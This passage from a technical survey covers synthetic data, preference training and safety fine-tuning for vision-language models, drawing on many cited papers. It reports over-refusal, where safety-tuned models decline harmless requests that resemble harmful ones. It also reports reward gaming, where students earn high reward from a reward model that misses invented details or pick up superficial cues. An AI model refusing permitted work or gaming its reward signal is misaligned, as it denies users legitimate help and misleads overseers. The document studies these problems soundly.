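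Small differences in these results mean little. Putting a meaningless "#" before every caption lowered the image generator's FID to 245.2, and the captioner's gain from relabelling is within the measured spread. A closed loop with 1,000 examples is a much harsher test than adding a million generated captions to a training set once.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved that collapse is certain in a simple closed loop. Let D be the chance that two words drawn from the model in the same context differ. If each generation learns only from n words generated by the previous one, the expected value after m generations is

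Dₘ = D₀ (1 − 1/n)ᵐ

With n = 100 and D₀ = 0.9, this falls to 0.33 after 100 generations and then approaches zero. A word that is missing from one sample gets a probability of zero and can't return, so eventually only one word is left.

If each generation also trains on N real examples, the variety stays close to its original level when N is large, even if generated examples far outnumber real ones. Keeping all the probabilities close to those of the first model is harder. Seddik and colleagues derived a guarantee for this that holds when the amount of generated data is exponentially smaller than the amount of real data, but using more generated data than that won't necessarily do any harm.

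The proof treats a language model as a table of word frequencies for each context. It assumes that finite samples are the only source of error, that the table can represent any distribution and that the real data remains available in every round. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare behaved as the theory predicts, drifting when trained only on generated text and staying stable when trained on a mixture of real and generated text. But the proof excludes systematic errors such as hallucination. Real data can keep herons in the captions, but the model may still describe Safari icons that aren't there.

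Xie and Hu describe a related result for image generators, which requires a good starting model and enough real data in every round. They also suggest limits on the share of synthetic data, such as 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions and at most 10% for medical or legal reasoning. These limits are best read as rules of thumb, since the safe share in the theory depends on the task.

### Can a student exceed its teacher?

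A student model trained on unfiltered data from a teacher model learns the teacher's systematic errors. With unlimited examples, the training loss is lowest when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does, so if the teacher always calls a heron a stork, the student will learn to do the same. This doesn't mean that a student can never be more accurate than its teacher.

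Random errors can partly cancel out. Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly 60% of the time and its wrong answers vary. A student that learns these probabilities and always gives the most likely answer will be right every time.

Sampling several answers to each question and keeping only those that pass a reliable checker can make the training set far more accurate than the teacher's typical answer. If the teacher is right 30% of the time, eight independent attempts have a 94% chance of including at least one correct answer (1 − 0.7⁸). More attempts don't help if the teacher never gives the right answer.

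Tencent first tuned its 7-billion-parameter captioning model on captions that GPT-4o had written and people had reviewed. The model then wrote eight captions for each image, a separate critic chose the best and the worst, and Tencent trained the model to prefer the best. The share of its captions without errors rose from 48.3% before any of this training to 77.9%. Progress levelled off after about 218,000 such pairs, then resumed when the team drew new captions from the improved model.

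The model clearly improved on its own earlier output, but some of the new information came from the critic, which consisted of two larger fine-tuned models with 72 billion parameters each. The critic's ability to detect errors, rather than the model's ability to write, would now limit the result.

Several teachers can give more varied answers and expose some of each other's mistakes. If three teachers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time. Real models fall somewhere in between. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.6 and ShareGPT4V's captioner both tend to get colours wrong, but LLaVA-1.6 also tends to get specific features wrong, and ShareGPT4V's captioner spatial relations. Each could correct some of the other's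 mistakes, but neither is a good check on colour. The missing Safari icon suggests that newer models also share some mistakes.

The argument is weakest when the answer doesn't come from the teacher. The small student model in Multimodal Self-Instruct beat GPT-4 Vision at reading road maps, and the one in Ultimate3D beat GPT-5.5 at judging which way objects faced, because programs had supplied the facts behind the answers they were trained on.

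Text is also easier to check when the facts it describes are known, even if a model wrote it. For *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of time series descriptions, people compared about 2,900 synthetic captions with the underlying numbers and found more than 98.6% correct. For charts, a tool such as DePlot can turn the picture back into a table, so a program can compare the values with the caption. An ordinary photograph has no such data, so a person or a model still has to interpret the picture correctly to check its caption.

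## Preference pairs and AI feedback

Training on checked answers shows a model what to write but doesn't single out the mistakes it tends to make. A preference pair can do this by setting a worse answer beside a better one. For a photograph of a kitchen, the worse answer might mention a kettle that isn't there, and the better one might describe the same kitchen without it. How much a student model learns about the picture from such a pair depends on who wrote the two answers and what else differs between them.

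### What the DPO loss rewards

Direct preference optimization starts from a standard aim in reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward r without moving far from a reference model. The reference is normally a frozen copy of the student from before this stage. For an image x, a request q and an answer y, training should maximise

average of r(x, q, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities p have moved from those of the reference, and β sets the price of moving. The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

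r(x, q, y) = β log [p(y | x, q) / p_ref(y | x, q)] + a constant for that image and request

A common statistical model of preferences sets the chance that the better answer y⁺ beats the worse answer y⁻ to σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constants cancel, so training needs no separate reward model, and the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β [log p(y⁺ | x, q)/p_ref(y⁺ | x, q) − log p(y⁻ | x, q)/p_ref(y⁻ | x, q)])

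At the start of training, the student and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the better answer 2.7 times as probable as before, a log-ratio of +1, and the worse one 37% as probable, a log-ratio of −1. With β = 0.1, the difference between the log-ratios multiplied by β is 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. Since σ(0.2) is 0.55, the loss falls to −ln 0.55 = 0.60.

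The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −3 would give the same loss, even though the better answer has also become less probable. The same formula works for pairs that compare other qualities, such as the refusal of harmful requests in the safety dataset SPA-VL.

### People compare answers, then correct them

The first preference labels came from humans. For *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of answers from a LLaVA-style model. Workers were told to put honesty first and to consider helpfulness only when neither answer contained a hallucination. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to raise the student model's reward. They named the result LLaVA-RLHF, after reinforcement learning from human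 feedback.

In early runs, the reward model sometimes failed to detect invented details, so the student could receive a high reward for a bad answer. The team therefore gave the reward model extra facts, such as five human captions for each COCO photograph. They also penalised wrong answers to questions with known answers, and penalised length, because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

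The 7-billion-parameter version's score rose from 86.3 to 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's answers against GPT-4's own. Scores rose by 14.5 points on reasoning questions and 4.4 on detailed descriptions. Fuller answers probably account for some of the gain. In one of the paper's showcase examples, the trained model names George Bush Intercontinental Airport from a sign that welcomes visitors to Houston, while the reference answer infers only that the photograph shows an airport in Houston.

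Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, argued that choosing between two long answers gives a confusing signal, because each may be right about different things. They split the difference between the answers into three parts:

Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n

Y_p is what people actually prefer, such as a correct count. Y_s is a superficial regularity, such as a word that happens to appear more often in the preferred answers. Y_n is random variation in wording. A student can lower its loss by learning Y_s, but this doesn't make it more useful.

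To fix this, the team had people correct only the wrong segments of an answer, so that little besides Y_p remains. They collected 1,400 corrected answers from Muffin, a 2023 model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. The average answer had 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrected segments concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Training gave tokens in corrected segments five times the weight of other tokens.

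People checked the answers to 146 test questions and found hallucinations in 74.7% of Muffin's. Supervised tuning on VQAv2's short human answers lowered the share to 65.1%, and training on the preference pairs then lowered it to 55.5%, so the pairs account for about half of the improvement. They still used human effort efficiently, since with 200 corrections the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF.

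### Planted mistakes and distorted images

A model can deliberately write the worse answer in a preference pair. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes POVID, a method that uses 17,000 of LLaVA's training answers as the preferred ones and has GPT-4 Vision add errors to copies of them. One photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television on board, and the altered description adds fishing poles. The errors include objects that are missing from the image but often appear with those in it, wrong relations between objects, and wrong attributes.

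POVID also causes errors in the student by adding noise to the image. For example, the correct word after "there are a knife and" is "plate", but with a certain amount of noise, the student assigns "fork" a higher probability because it relies more on which objects usually appear together. POVID collects such words during training, and the student predicts each one from the noisy image and the correct words before it. These errors therefore change as the student changes, while those from GPT-4 Vision stay fixed.

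In the team's own test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 66.8% to 31.8%. It fell to 39.6% with planted errors alone and to 50.4% with noisy images alone. Retests found smaller and inconsistent reductions, from 55.7% to 50.7% in one and from 51.3% to 31.6% in another, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Zhou and colleagues call the preferred answers ground truth, but these answers come from the LLaVA data, in which HalluciDoctor found many invented objects. A pair can therefore teach the student to prefer one false description to another. Also, if the student would never have invented the fishing poles in the rejected answer, making them less probable does little to correct the errors it does make.

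### A model judges the student's own answers

Sampling both answers from the student avoids this problem. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, had the student answer the same request several times with the same settings, so the answers differed in content but shared a style. A language model split each answer into separate claims and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A judge model answered from the picture, and the score was

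score = −(number of claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes")

An answer with one rejected claim scores −1 and is preferred over an answer with three, which scores −3. The team kept at most two pairs per request, trained the student with DPO, and repeated the process four times with new answers from the updated student.

Splitting answers into claims made the judgements much more reliable. People agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, but with only 66.7% when the same kind of judge gave each whole answer an overall score. Both figures are raised by ties, because a pair counted as agreement if people found the judge's preferred answer at least as good as the other.

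The judge for LLaVA-1.5-7B was LLaVA-NeXT, a 34-billion-parameter model from early 2024. On Object HalBench, which compares the objects in a description with annotated photographs, the share of answers that mentioned an absent object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. When people looked for errors of any kind, the share of answers with a hallucination fell only from 67.1% to 44.5%. Object HalBench covers common objects and misses wrong colours, numbers and actions, so it overstates the improvement.

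The scoring rule also favours answers with fewer claims. An answer with ten correct claims and one wrong one scores −1, so it ranks below an answer with two correct claims and no wrong ones, which scores 0. Yu and colleagues partly guarded against this by dropping pairs until the average difference in length was under one word, but a vague sentence can be as long as a specific one.

### Generated pictures with a text-only judge

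*Synth-Align* (Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung, 2024) shows what can go wrong when the judge can't use the picture. It used GPT-4 to write prompts on ten topics and Stable Diffusion to draw four pictures for each. A reward model trained on human opinions of generated pictures chose the best one. GPT-4o then wrote a question, several open multimodal models answered it, and a second reward model ranked the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

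That second model, ArmoRM, is a text-only language model, and the formula for its score includes the answer but not the image. It can therefore detect a repetitive or speculative answer, but can't check whether a train in the picture is crossing a bridge. In the paper's train example, the question already mentions the bridge, the river and the skyscrapers, and the preferred answer mostly repeats these details and praises the view.

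Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 such pairs had mixed results. On MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions graded by GPT-4, the rate of hallucinated answers fell from 51% to 25%. On AMBER, which uses about 1,000 annotated photographs, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image barely changed, from 7.7% to 7.5%. On Object HalBench, fewer answers contained an absent object, but the reported share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 12.7% to 24.8%. The figures for the model before this training match those in the POVID paper, so the rise may come from a difference in how the two teams ran the test. The same 9,000 pairs made the newer LLaVA-1.6 slightly worse on both Object HalBench measures, and 12,000 pairs made it slightly better.

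### When the comparison doesn't need the image

The student model may ignore the image even when the judge had full access to it. Every term in the DPO loss includes the image, but the student can reduce the loss using the text alone. For example, if the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be cautious and the rejected ones often mention smiling families, the student can make cautious answers more probable for every image.

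*mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training depends on images by deleting them from 10,000 preference pairs before training Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2024. Bunny scored about the same on MMHal-Bench as it did when trained with the images, or slightly better. The test covered only one small model and 96 questions, but the result is striking because this training is supposed to improve grounding.

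Their method, mDPO, adds pairs in which the request and the answer stay the same and only the image changes:

image loss = −log σ(β [log p(y⁺ | x, q)/p_ref(y⁺ | x, q) − log p(y⁺ | x′, q)/p_ref(y⁺ | x′, q)])

Here x′ is a worse image, made by randomly cropping less than 20% of the original. Suppose the student has made the better answer more probable regardless of the image, with a log-ratio of +1 for both. The bracket is then 0 and the image loss stays at 0.69, even though the ordinary DPO loss might have fallen. If the log-ratio is +1 for the full image and −1 for the crop, the image loss falls to 0.60.

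Rearranging the bracket shows a close relation to VisNec's score for visual necessity. The bracket equals the increase since the start of training in

log p(y⁺ | x, q) − log p(y⁺ | x′, q)

which is how much the full picture helps to predict the answer, compared with the crop. VisNec uses such a difference to choose examples, and mDPO trains the student to enlarge it.

A further term, the anchor, penalises the student if the better answer becomes less probable than it was at the start, as it does when the log-ratios are −1 and −3. The table gives the share of answers or descriptions that mention an object not in the image, and "coverage" is the share of annotated objects that the descriptions mention.

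| Model and training | Object HalBench | AMBER | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| With DPO | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| With mDPO | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| With DPO | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| With mDPO | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Bunny's improvement came with a loss of coverage, so part of it reflects shorter or more guarded descriptions. LLaVA's coverage held steady, so its improvement is better evidence of grounding. Bunny also improved on questions with a false premise, such as those about something that isn't in the picture. Its average grade on these rose from 0.83 to 4.17 out of 6, compared with 1.50 with ordinary DPO, though there are only 12 such questions.

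The choice of the worse image strongly affects how much the model hallucinates. When Wang and colleagues used an unrelated photograph instead of a crop, Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.7%, about the same as with no image loss (40.3%). An unrelated photograph is too easy to reject. Crops are also imperfect, because the answer may still be true of the part that remains. RLHF-V reports a different problem with cropping. Random crops during ordinary training made its model hallucinate more, because the text then described things outside the frame.

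### Answers the student would hardly ever write

A student model can struggle to learn from GPT-4 Vision's corrections even when they are accurate. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) attribute this to how much the corrections differ from the student's own answers. They call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it a reasonable probability, and off-policy if that probability is close to zero. They argue theoretically that DPO can never teach an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability, because the KL divergence would become infinite if the student gave it any probability. A language model gives nearly every sentence some tiny probability, so in practice the argument implies only that off-policy answers are hard to learn.

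For example, a preferred answer of 100 tokens has a total log-probability of about −300 if the student gives its tokens an average probability of 5%. If training raises this total to −280 without changing the probability of the worse answer, the log-ratio is +20. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, which leaves a much weaker training signal. But the average probability per token has only risen from 5% to about 6%, so the student will still almost never write that answer. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO hardly changed the probability of 200 heavily revised answers.

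OPA-DPO adds a supervised step before DPO. The student answers 4,800 requests, and GPT-4 Vision corrects the answers with as few changes as possible. The student then trains on the corrected answers, together with reference answers from RLAIF-V's data, until it no longer assigns such answers a low probability. DPO follows, with the tuned student as the new reference. This stage also includes image pairs like mDPO's, with 30% of the pixels masked, and an anchor.

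For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of AMBER descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image was 11.6% with the supervised step and 22.6% without it. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 12.8% and 27.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance between the answers and the student's own outputs, because the supervised step also gives the student extra training on good answers.

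RLAIF-V provides a second comparison, using one set of requests. Training LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of its own answers brought its hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 10.1%. When human-corrected answers replaced the preferred ones, the rate was 25.7%, even though the corrected answers were more accurate. Yu and colleagues suspect that the student learned superficial differences between the corrected answers and its own, which is the Y_s problem again.

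On-policy data helps but isn't essential. The RLAIF-V preference pairs made from the answers of OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2024, also reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 and two smaller models, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM.

### Guiding the student with a visual cue

In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (June 2026) introduced ViPSy, a method designed to keep the answers close to the student's own while including more of what the image shows. The student first captions a photograph several times, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generates a new image from each caption. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each new image with the original and lists the objects and details that appear in both. It then merges the lists into one "visual cue", favouring items that recur across them.

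An invented dog in one caption may lead to a dog in one generated picture, but the comparison with the original should keep the dog out of the cue. The cue can miss things the student never mentions, because they are less likely to appear in the generated pictures.

The student next describes the original photograph eight times with the cue in its prompt, and the judge chooses the best- and worst-grounded descriptions. For a street scene with one bicycle on the left, the preferred description places it correctly, while the rejected one puts it on the right and adds a second bicycle. Training uses ordinary DPO with only the original image and request as input, so the student has to learn to write the better description without the cue or the generated pictures.

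Nam and Jeong compared ViPSy with earlier methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two columns give the share of answers that mention an object absent from the image, and the others give accuracy. MMStar is a general test, and the tests in the last two columns depend heavily on perception.

| Method | Object HalBench | AMBER | HallusionBench | MMStar | MMVP pairs | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
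| None | 51.3 | 36.8 | 46.8 | 33.4 | 23.3 | 61.9 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 52.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 20.1 | 12.0 | 27.8 |
| POVID | 31.6 | 28.7 | 46.5 | 33.6 | 25.3 | 62.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 8.6 | 15.8 | 35.1 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 42.4 |
| OPA-DPO | 8.6 | 13.7 | 47.9 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 59.5 |
| ViPSy | 4.0 | 9.6 | 48.1 | 35.4 | 30.6 | 64.4 |

ViPSy has the fewest object hallucinations and, unlike most of the others, doesn't do worse on the other benchmarks. RLAIF-V's low scores on HallusionBench and CV-Bench most clearly show that a model can stop inventing objects and still get worse at other questions about images. LLaVA-RLHF started from a different version of LLaVA. Its MMStar score is below chance for four options, so the scoring program probably couldn't read some of its answers. The table omits coverage, which would show whether ViPSy's descriptions also mention less of what is in the image.

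The experiments that vary one part of the method are more informative than the ranking. In these experiments, the hallucination score averages five error rates from Object HalBench and AMBER, and the general score averages MMStar, MMVP and CV-Bench.

| Source of the pairs | Hallucination | General |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.24 | 39.53 |
| Student's answers, no cue | 7.14 | 42.50 |
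| Student's answers, cue from crops of the photograph | 4.76 | 42.43 |
| Student's answers, cue from generated pictures | 3.72 | 43.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B's answers, same cue | 11.22 | 41.80 |
| GPT-5 mini's answers, same cue | 15.64 | 41.07 |

Most of the improvement came from having a strong judge rank the student's own answers without a cue. Adding the cue roughly halved the remaining errors, and drawing it from generated pictures was only about a point better than using simple crops. The last two rows are the best evidence for on-policy data, because answers from much stronger models gave far worse results with the same cue. Those answers may be too different from the student's own for it to learn from them. The rejected ones also contain another model's mistakes, as POVID's do.

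LLaVA-1.5 was almost three years old when Nam and Jeong published these results. On newer models the gains are smaller:

| Base model | Released | Hallucination | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 2024 | 6.66 → 5.84 | 48.87 → 50.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2025 | 9.48 → 8.16 | 64.90 → 66.10 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2025 | 11.52 → 8.70 | 57.97 → 59.53 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2025 | 8.66 → 6.78 | 69.07 → 69.77 |

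ViPSy removed 85% of LLaVA-1.5's measured errors but only 12% to 24% of these models' errors. These models had fewer obvious mistakes left, and the judge had a smaller advantage over them. A method that works very well on LLaVA-1.5 may therefore do little for a current model, and most of the evidence on preference pairs comes from LLaVA-1.5 and other models from the same period.

### Human and AI feedback compared

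AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback. The human comparisons for LLaVA-RLHF cost 30 cents each. Collecting RLAIF-V's data on about 16,000 requests for the 7-billion-parameter model took 48 hours on eight A100 processors. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that is about $770, or 5 cents per request. The larger advantage is that a developer can repeat the process whenever the student changes, which keeps the data on-policy, whereas human corrections to Muffin's answers remain specific to Muffin's mistakes.

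In the RLAIF-V experiment, training on AI feedback gave a hallucination rate of 10.1% on Object HalBench, against 28.5% for training on the original human corrections. This doesn't show that the AI judge was more accurate than people, because the human corrections were made to other models' answers, while the AI feedback was on answers from the model being trained.

RLHF-V found that human annotators often couldn't agree on which of two long answers was better overall. Correcting a wrong number is a clearer task. A judge model also appears to do better when it assesses one claim at a time, with agreement rising from 66.7% to 96.7%.

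The main risk with AI feedback is that the judge and the student make the same mistakes. In one RLAIF-V experiment, OmniLMM served as its own judge, and the share of its answers in which people found a hallucination still fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. The remaining mistakes may include many that OmniLMM would also accept as the judge. Adding RLHF-V's human corrections to the AI feedback reduced hallucination further, which suggests that the two kinds of feedback catch somewhat different errors.

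Nam and Jeong compared their judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, with two others. It made the same choices as Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 98.4% of cases and as GPT-5 mini in 95.8%. They take this agreement as a sign that the choices don't depend on one judge's bias. It does rule out quirks of a single model, but judges can miss the same errors, as in *DetailVerifyBench*, and would then agree just as often. This risk is greater for a student close to the judge's level than for LLaVA-1.5, whose errors are cruder and easier to catch.

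### Fuller answers, cautious answers and grounded ones

People also prefer answers for reasons other than accuracy. In *OmniAlign-V*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) were concerned that multimodal models give dull, brief replies to open-ended questions, so they built 200,000 examples with varied questions and detailed answers, many of them generated by GPT-4o. They chose photographs with many recognisable objects so that there would be plenty to discuss. They report that both supervised tuning and DPO with this data made models' answers more appealing, while scores on standard image questions stayed level or improved.

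They first tried to get the same effect from text alone. Replacing the 40,000 text-only examples in LLaVA-NeXT's data with 80,000 better ones raised a model's win rate against GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval, a text-only test of preferred answers, from 31.7% to 75.2%. The more pleasing style didn't carry over to answers about images. On WildVision, which tests preferences for such answers, the win rate fell from 18.4% to 16.8%, and scores on MM-Vet and a test of reading text in images also fell.

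An answer can also have a pleasing style without being grounded in the picture. The paper's opening example contrasts an 85-word description of a cathedral with a 268-word answer in the style that Zhao and colleagues want. The short one describes the building against a clear blue sky, so the photograph presumably shows the outside. The long one lists ribbed vaults, which are part of the ceiling. The student model can learn to add such details from what Gothic cathedrals usually have, and a judge scoring for rich knowledge may well reward them.

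Pairs that target hallucination pull the other way, toward saying less. Yang and colleagues observed that their trained models became slightly conservative and left out uncertain details. Their comparison of methods on AMBER, all with LLaVA-1.5-7B, makes it possible to separate caution from better use of the picture:

| Training | Descriptions with an absent object | Annotated objects mentioned |
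|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| mDPO | 24.5% | 52.4% |
| OPA-DPO, supervised step only | 23.2% | 52.8% |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2% | 50.4% |
| OPA-DPO, both steps | 11.6% | 47.9% |

With mDPO, the model named fewer absent objects and slightly more of those present, so caution can't explain the improvement. Supervised tuning on corrected answers did at least as well with about half as many examples and no preference pairs. The DPO step that followed halved the share of faulty descriptions, but it also lowered the share of pictured objects the model mentioned by about five percentage points. Some of that gain came from better accuracy and some from mentioning fewer objects, and a test that counts only hallucinations can't separate the two.

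## Generated data for teaching safe behaviour

Caution has a drawback in safety training too, because the most cautious answer is a refusal. A model should decline to help someone cause harm but still answer harmless requests that look similar. Other models write much of the training data for this, including both the requests and the answers. The data is useful only if the student model learns to recognise harm, including harm that only the image shows, but it may instead learn to refuse certain kinds of wording.

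### Why refusals weaken

Most multimodal models start from a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, tested how well models keep refusing after instruction tuning with images. They gave the same text-only questions from XSTest to the language model Vicuna-7B and to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on it. XSTest mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. Vicuna answered 9.5% of the harmful questions and LLaVA answered 26.5%. LLaVA also answered more of the harmless ones, 91.2% compared with 74.0%, so tuning had made it more willing to answer in general.

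Some of the tuning data was harmful. A safety classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training set, much of which language models had written. When Zong and colleagues removed these examples and retrained the model, it still answered 22.5% of the harmful questions. Removing them worked better for the 13-billion-parameter version, lowering its rate from 10.0% to 6.5%, close to the original language model's 5.5%. The remaining loss of safety probably comes from training on hundreds of thousands of examples in which the right response is nearly always to comply.

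Images cause a further problem because a language model learns to refuse from text, without training on the projector's output for harmful images. On the team's own image test, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 87.5% of harmful requests about harmless images and 72.6% of requests about harmful images. These figures count every reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so they probably include some harmless replies.

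### Harm in the picture, the words or both together

A hateful meme is harmful whatever the user asks about it, and a request for help with fraud is harmful whatever photograph comes with it. In other cases, the harm exists only in the combination. Qu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios*, give the mild example of a photograph of a bookshop with a message about heating. Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest a fire risk, because the shop is full of paper. If J is a correct safety judgement, then

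J(text) = safe, J(image) = safe, J(text, image) = unsafe

A model can refuse an openly harmful request without using the picture at all. It can't do this in the bookshop example, so combined cases are the ones that force a student model to connect the words with the image. They are also the hardest to collect, because searching for harmful pictures or harmful sentences won't find them.

### VLGuard and SPA-VL

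Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, an early safety training set for multimodal models, from existing collections of memes, advertisements and other images. GPT-4 Vision classified each image as harmful or harmless. For each harmful image, it wrote an instruction and an answer explaining what was wrong with the image. For each harmless image, it wrote two instructions, an acceptable one with a helpful answer and an unacceptable one with a refusal. The training set has 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless images, and about 3,000 pairs of instructions and answers.

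VLGuard pairs each harmless image with two instructions, one to answer and one to refuse, which stops the student from refusing because of the image alone. But the student can tell the two instructions apart by their text. VLGuard has no corresponding examples where the instruction stays the same and a different image changes the right answer.

Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples, which took less than an hour on two A100 processors. The model then answered 0.9% of harmful requests about harmless images and 0.2% of requests about harmful images. In another run, they used a smaller training set with no privacy examples, and the model still refused every request about harmful privacy-related images. They take this as a sign that the training generalises to new kinds of harm, but a model that refused too readily would produce the same result.

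SPA-VL is much larger and consists of 100,788 preference pairs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched a huge web collection for images related to 53 kinds of harm. Google's Gemini wrote an easy question, a harder question and a statement for each image. Twelve models supplied answers, and a safety classifier sorted the models into groups by how safe their answers were. The researchers drew two answers from different groups, and GPT-4 Vision chose the better one for harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped.

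The classifier still rated 11.7% of the chosen answers in the training set unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. Some chosen answers are therefore only the less harmful of two bad options, but DPO still makes them more probable relative to the rejected answers. People agreed with 94% to 98% of GPT-4 Vision's choices in a sample, so the main problem is the quality of the available answers.

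Training LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on 30,000 of these pairs lowered its unsafe-response rate from 44.2% to zero on SPA-VL's 265-question test. On MM-SafetyBench, a separate test with harmful requests and images, the rate fell from 20.5% to 0.6%. Safe models alone seldom provide examples of what to avoid, and drawing answers from a wider range of models worked better. With about 10,000 pairs, the MM-SafetyBench rate was 9.7% when the answers came from the three safest models and 2.5% when they came from all twelve.

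Helpfulness scores rose too, but GPT-4 took safety into account when assigning them, and the chosen answers were about a fifth longer than the rejected ones. The scores therefore don't measure whether the model still answers harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

### Starting from the photograph

VLGuard and SPA-VL both start from lists of known harms. Qu and colleagues start from ordinary photographs instead, so that the pictures determine which risks enter the data. Their process has five main steps:

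1. Gemini 1.5 Flash looks at a COCO photograph and identifies a hidden danger, such as fire in a forest.
2. It proposes an activity that is harmless elsewhere but risky in that place, and turns it into a natural first-person message that doesn't mention the scene.
3. The system groups the risks it has found. From 10,000 photographs it found 39 scenarios, which form 12 categories.
4. It uses keywords from each scenario to find more photographs and write more messages.
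5. A second model, InternVL2.5-78B, checks that the image and the message are each safe alone and that their combination creates the intended risk.

This produced 35,610 pairs of images and messages. People inspected 500 of them and found that all met the requirements.

To get an unsafe answer, the pipeline gives Gemini only the message, and Gemini replies with encouragement because the message doesn't reveal the danger. To get a safe answer, the pipeline supplies the photograph and the name of the risk. The unsafe answer therefore resembles the output of a model that ignored the photograph, which makes it a good rejected answer in a preference pair for teaching grounding.

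Qu and colleagues used the data to train Llama-3.2-11B-Vision as a safety judge rather than an assistant, and tested it on other datasets. It scored 21.6% on SIUO, a test of combined harm, compared with 12.9% for a judge trained on the same amount of VLGuard data. On MSSBench, which also tests combined harm, it scored 30.3% and the VLGuard judge 33.2%. Guessing between "safe" and "unsafe" should give about 50%, so these judges were all poor and the comparison is little evidence of the data's value. Every pair in the dataset also involves a risk, so an assistant trained only on the safe answers could learn to give a warning every time without checking the photograph.

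### Is text-only safety data enough?

Collecting matched images and requests is expensive, and many safety datasets already exist as text. Since every input ends up in the language model, it might be enough to retrain that part on text. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, provide the best evidence for this view. They used unlearning, which trains a model away from unwanted outputs, with the loss

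loss = −0.5 · loss(harmful answer) + loss(refusal) + KL(original ‖ new)

The minus sign makes harmful answers less likely, the second term makes refusals more likely, and the last term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests. Training changes only the language model and uses no images.

Text-only unlearning cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe-response rate from 75.7% to 7.5% and from 37.5% to 1.8% on two sets of image-and-text requests designed to defeat refusals. Unlearning with image examples left higher rates, 28.5% and 21.0%, and took 14.7 hours instead of 2.2. Text-only unlearning didn't lower accuracy on VQAv2, but it reduced a score for the quality of answers to written questions from 0.49 to 0.31.

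The image examples came from one small collection, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using images from the effect of the range of harms covered. Ordinary supervised tuning on a more varied image collection lowered the two rates to 7.9% and 6.8%. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that coverage of harms matters more than whether the data includes images.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *VLSBench* that text-only training looks sufficient because the words in common safety tests already reveal the harm. After they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone, it responded safely to 96.4% and 99.6% of requests in two such tests, almost the same as after DPO with images. Training with images worked better on their own test, where the wording is neutral and the image shows the harm. When they repeated the text-only unlearning, the model produced repetitive text and scored zero on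 MME. Chakraborty and colleagues saw no such collapse on VQAv2, so the method may be sensitive to its settings or to the type of question.

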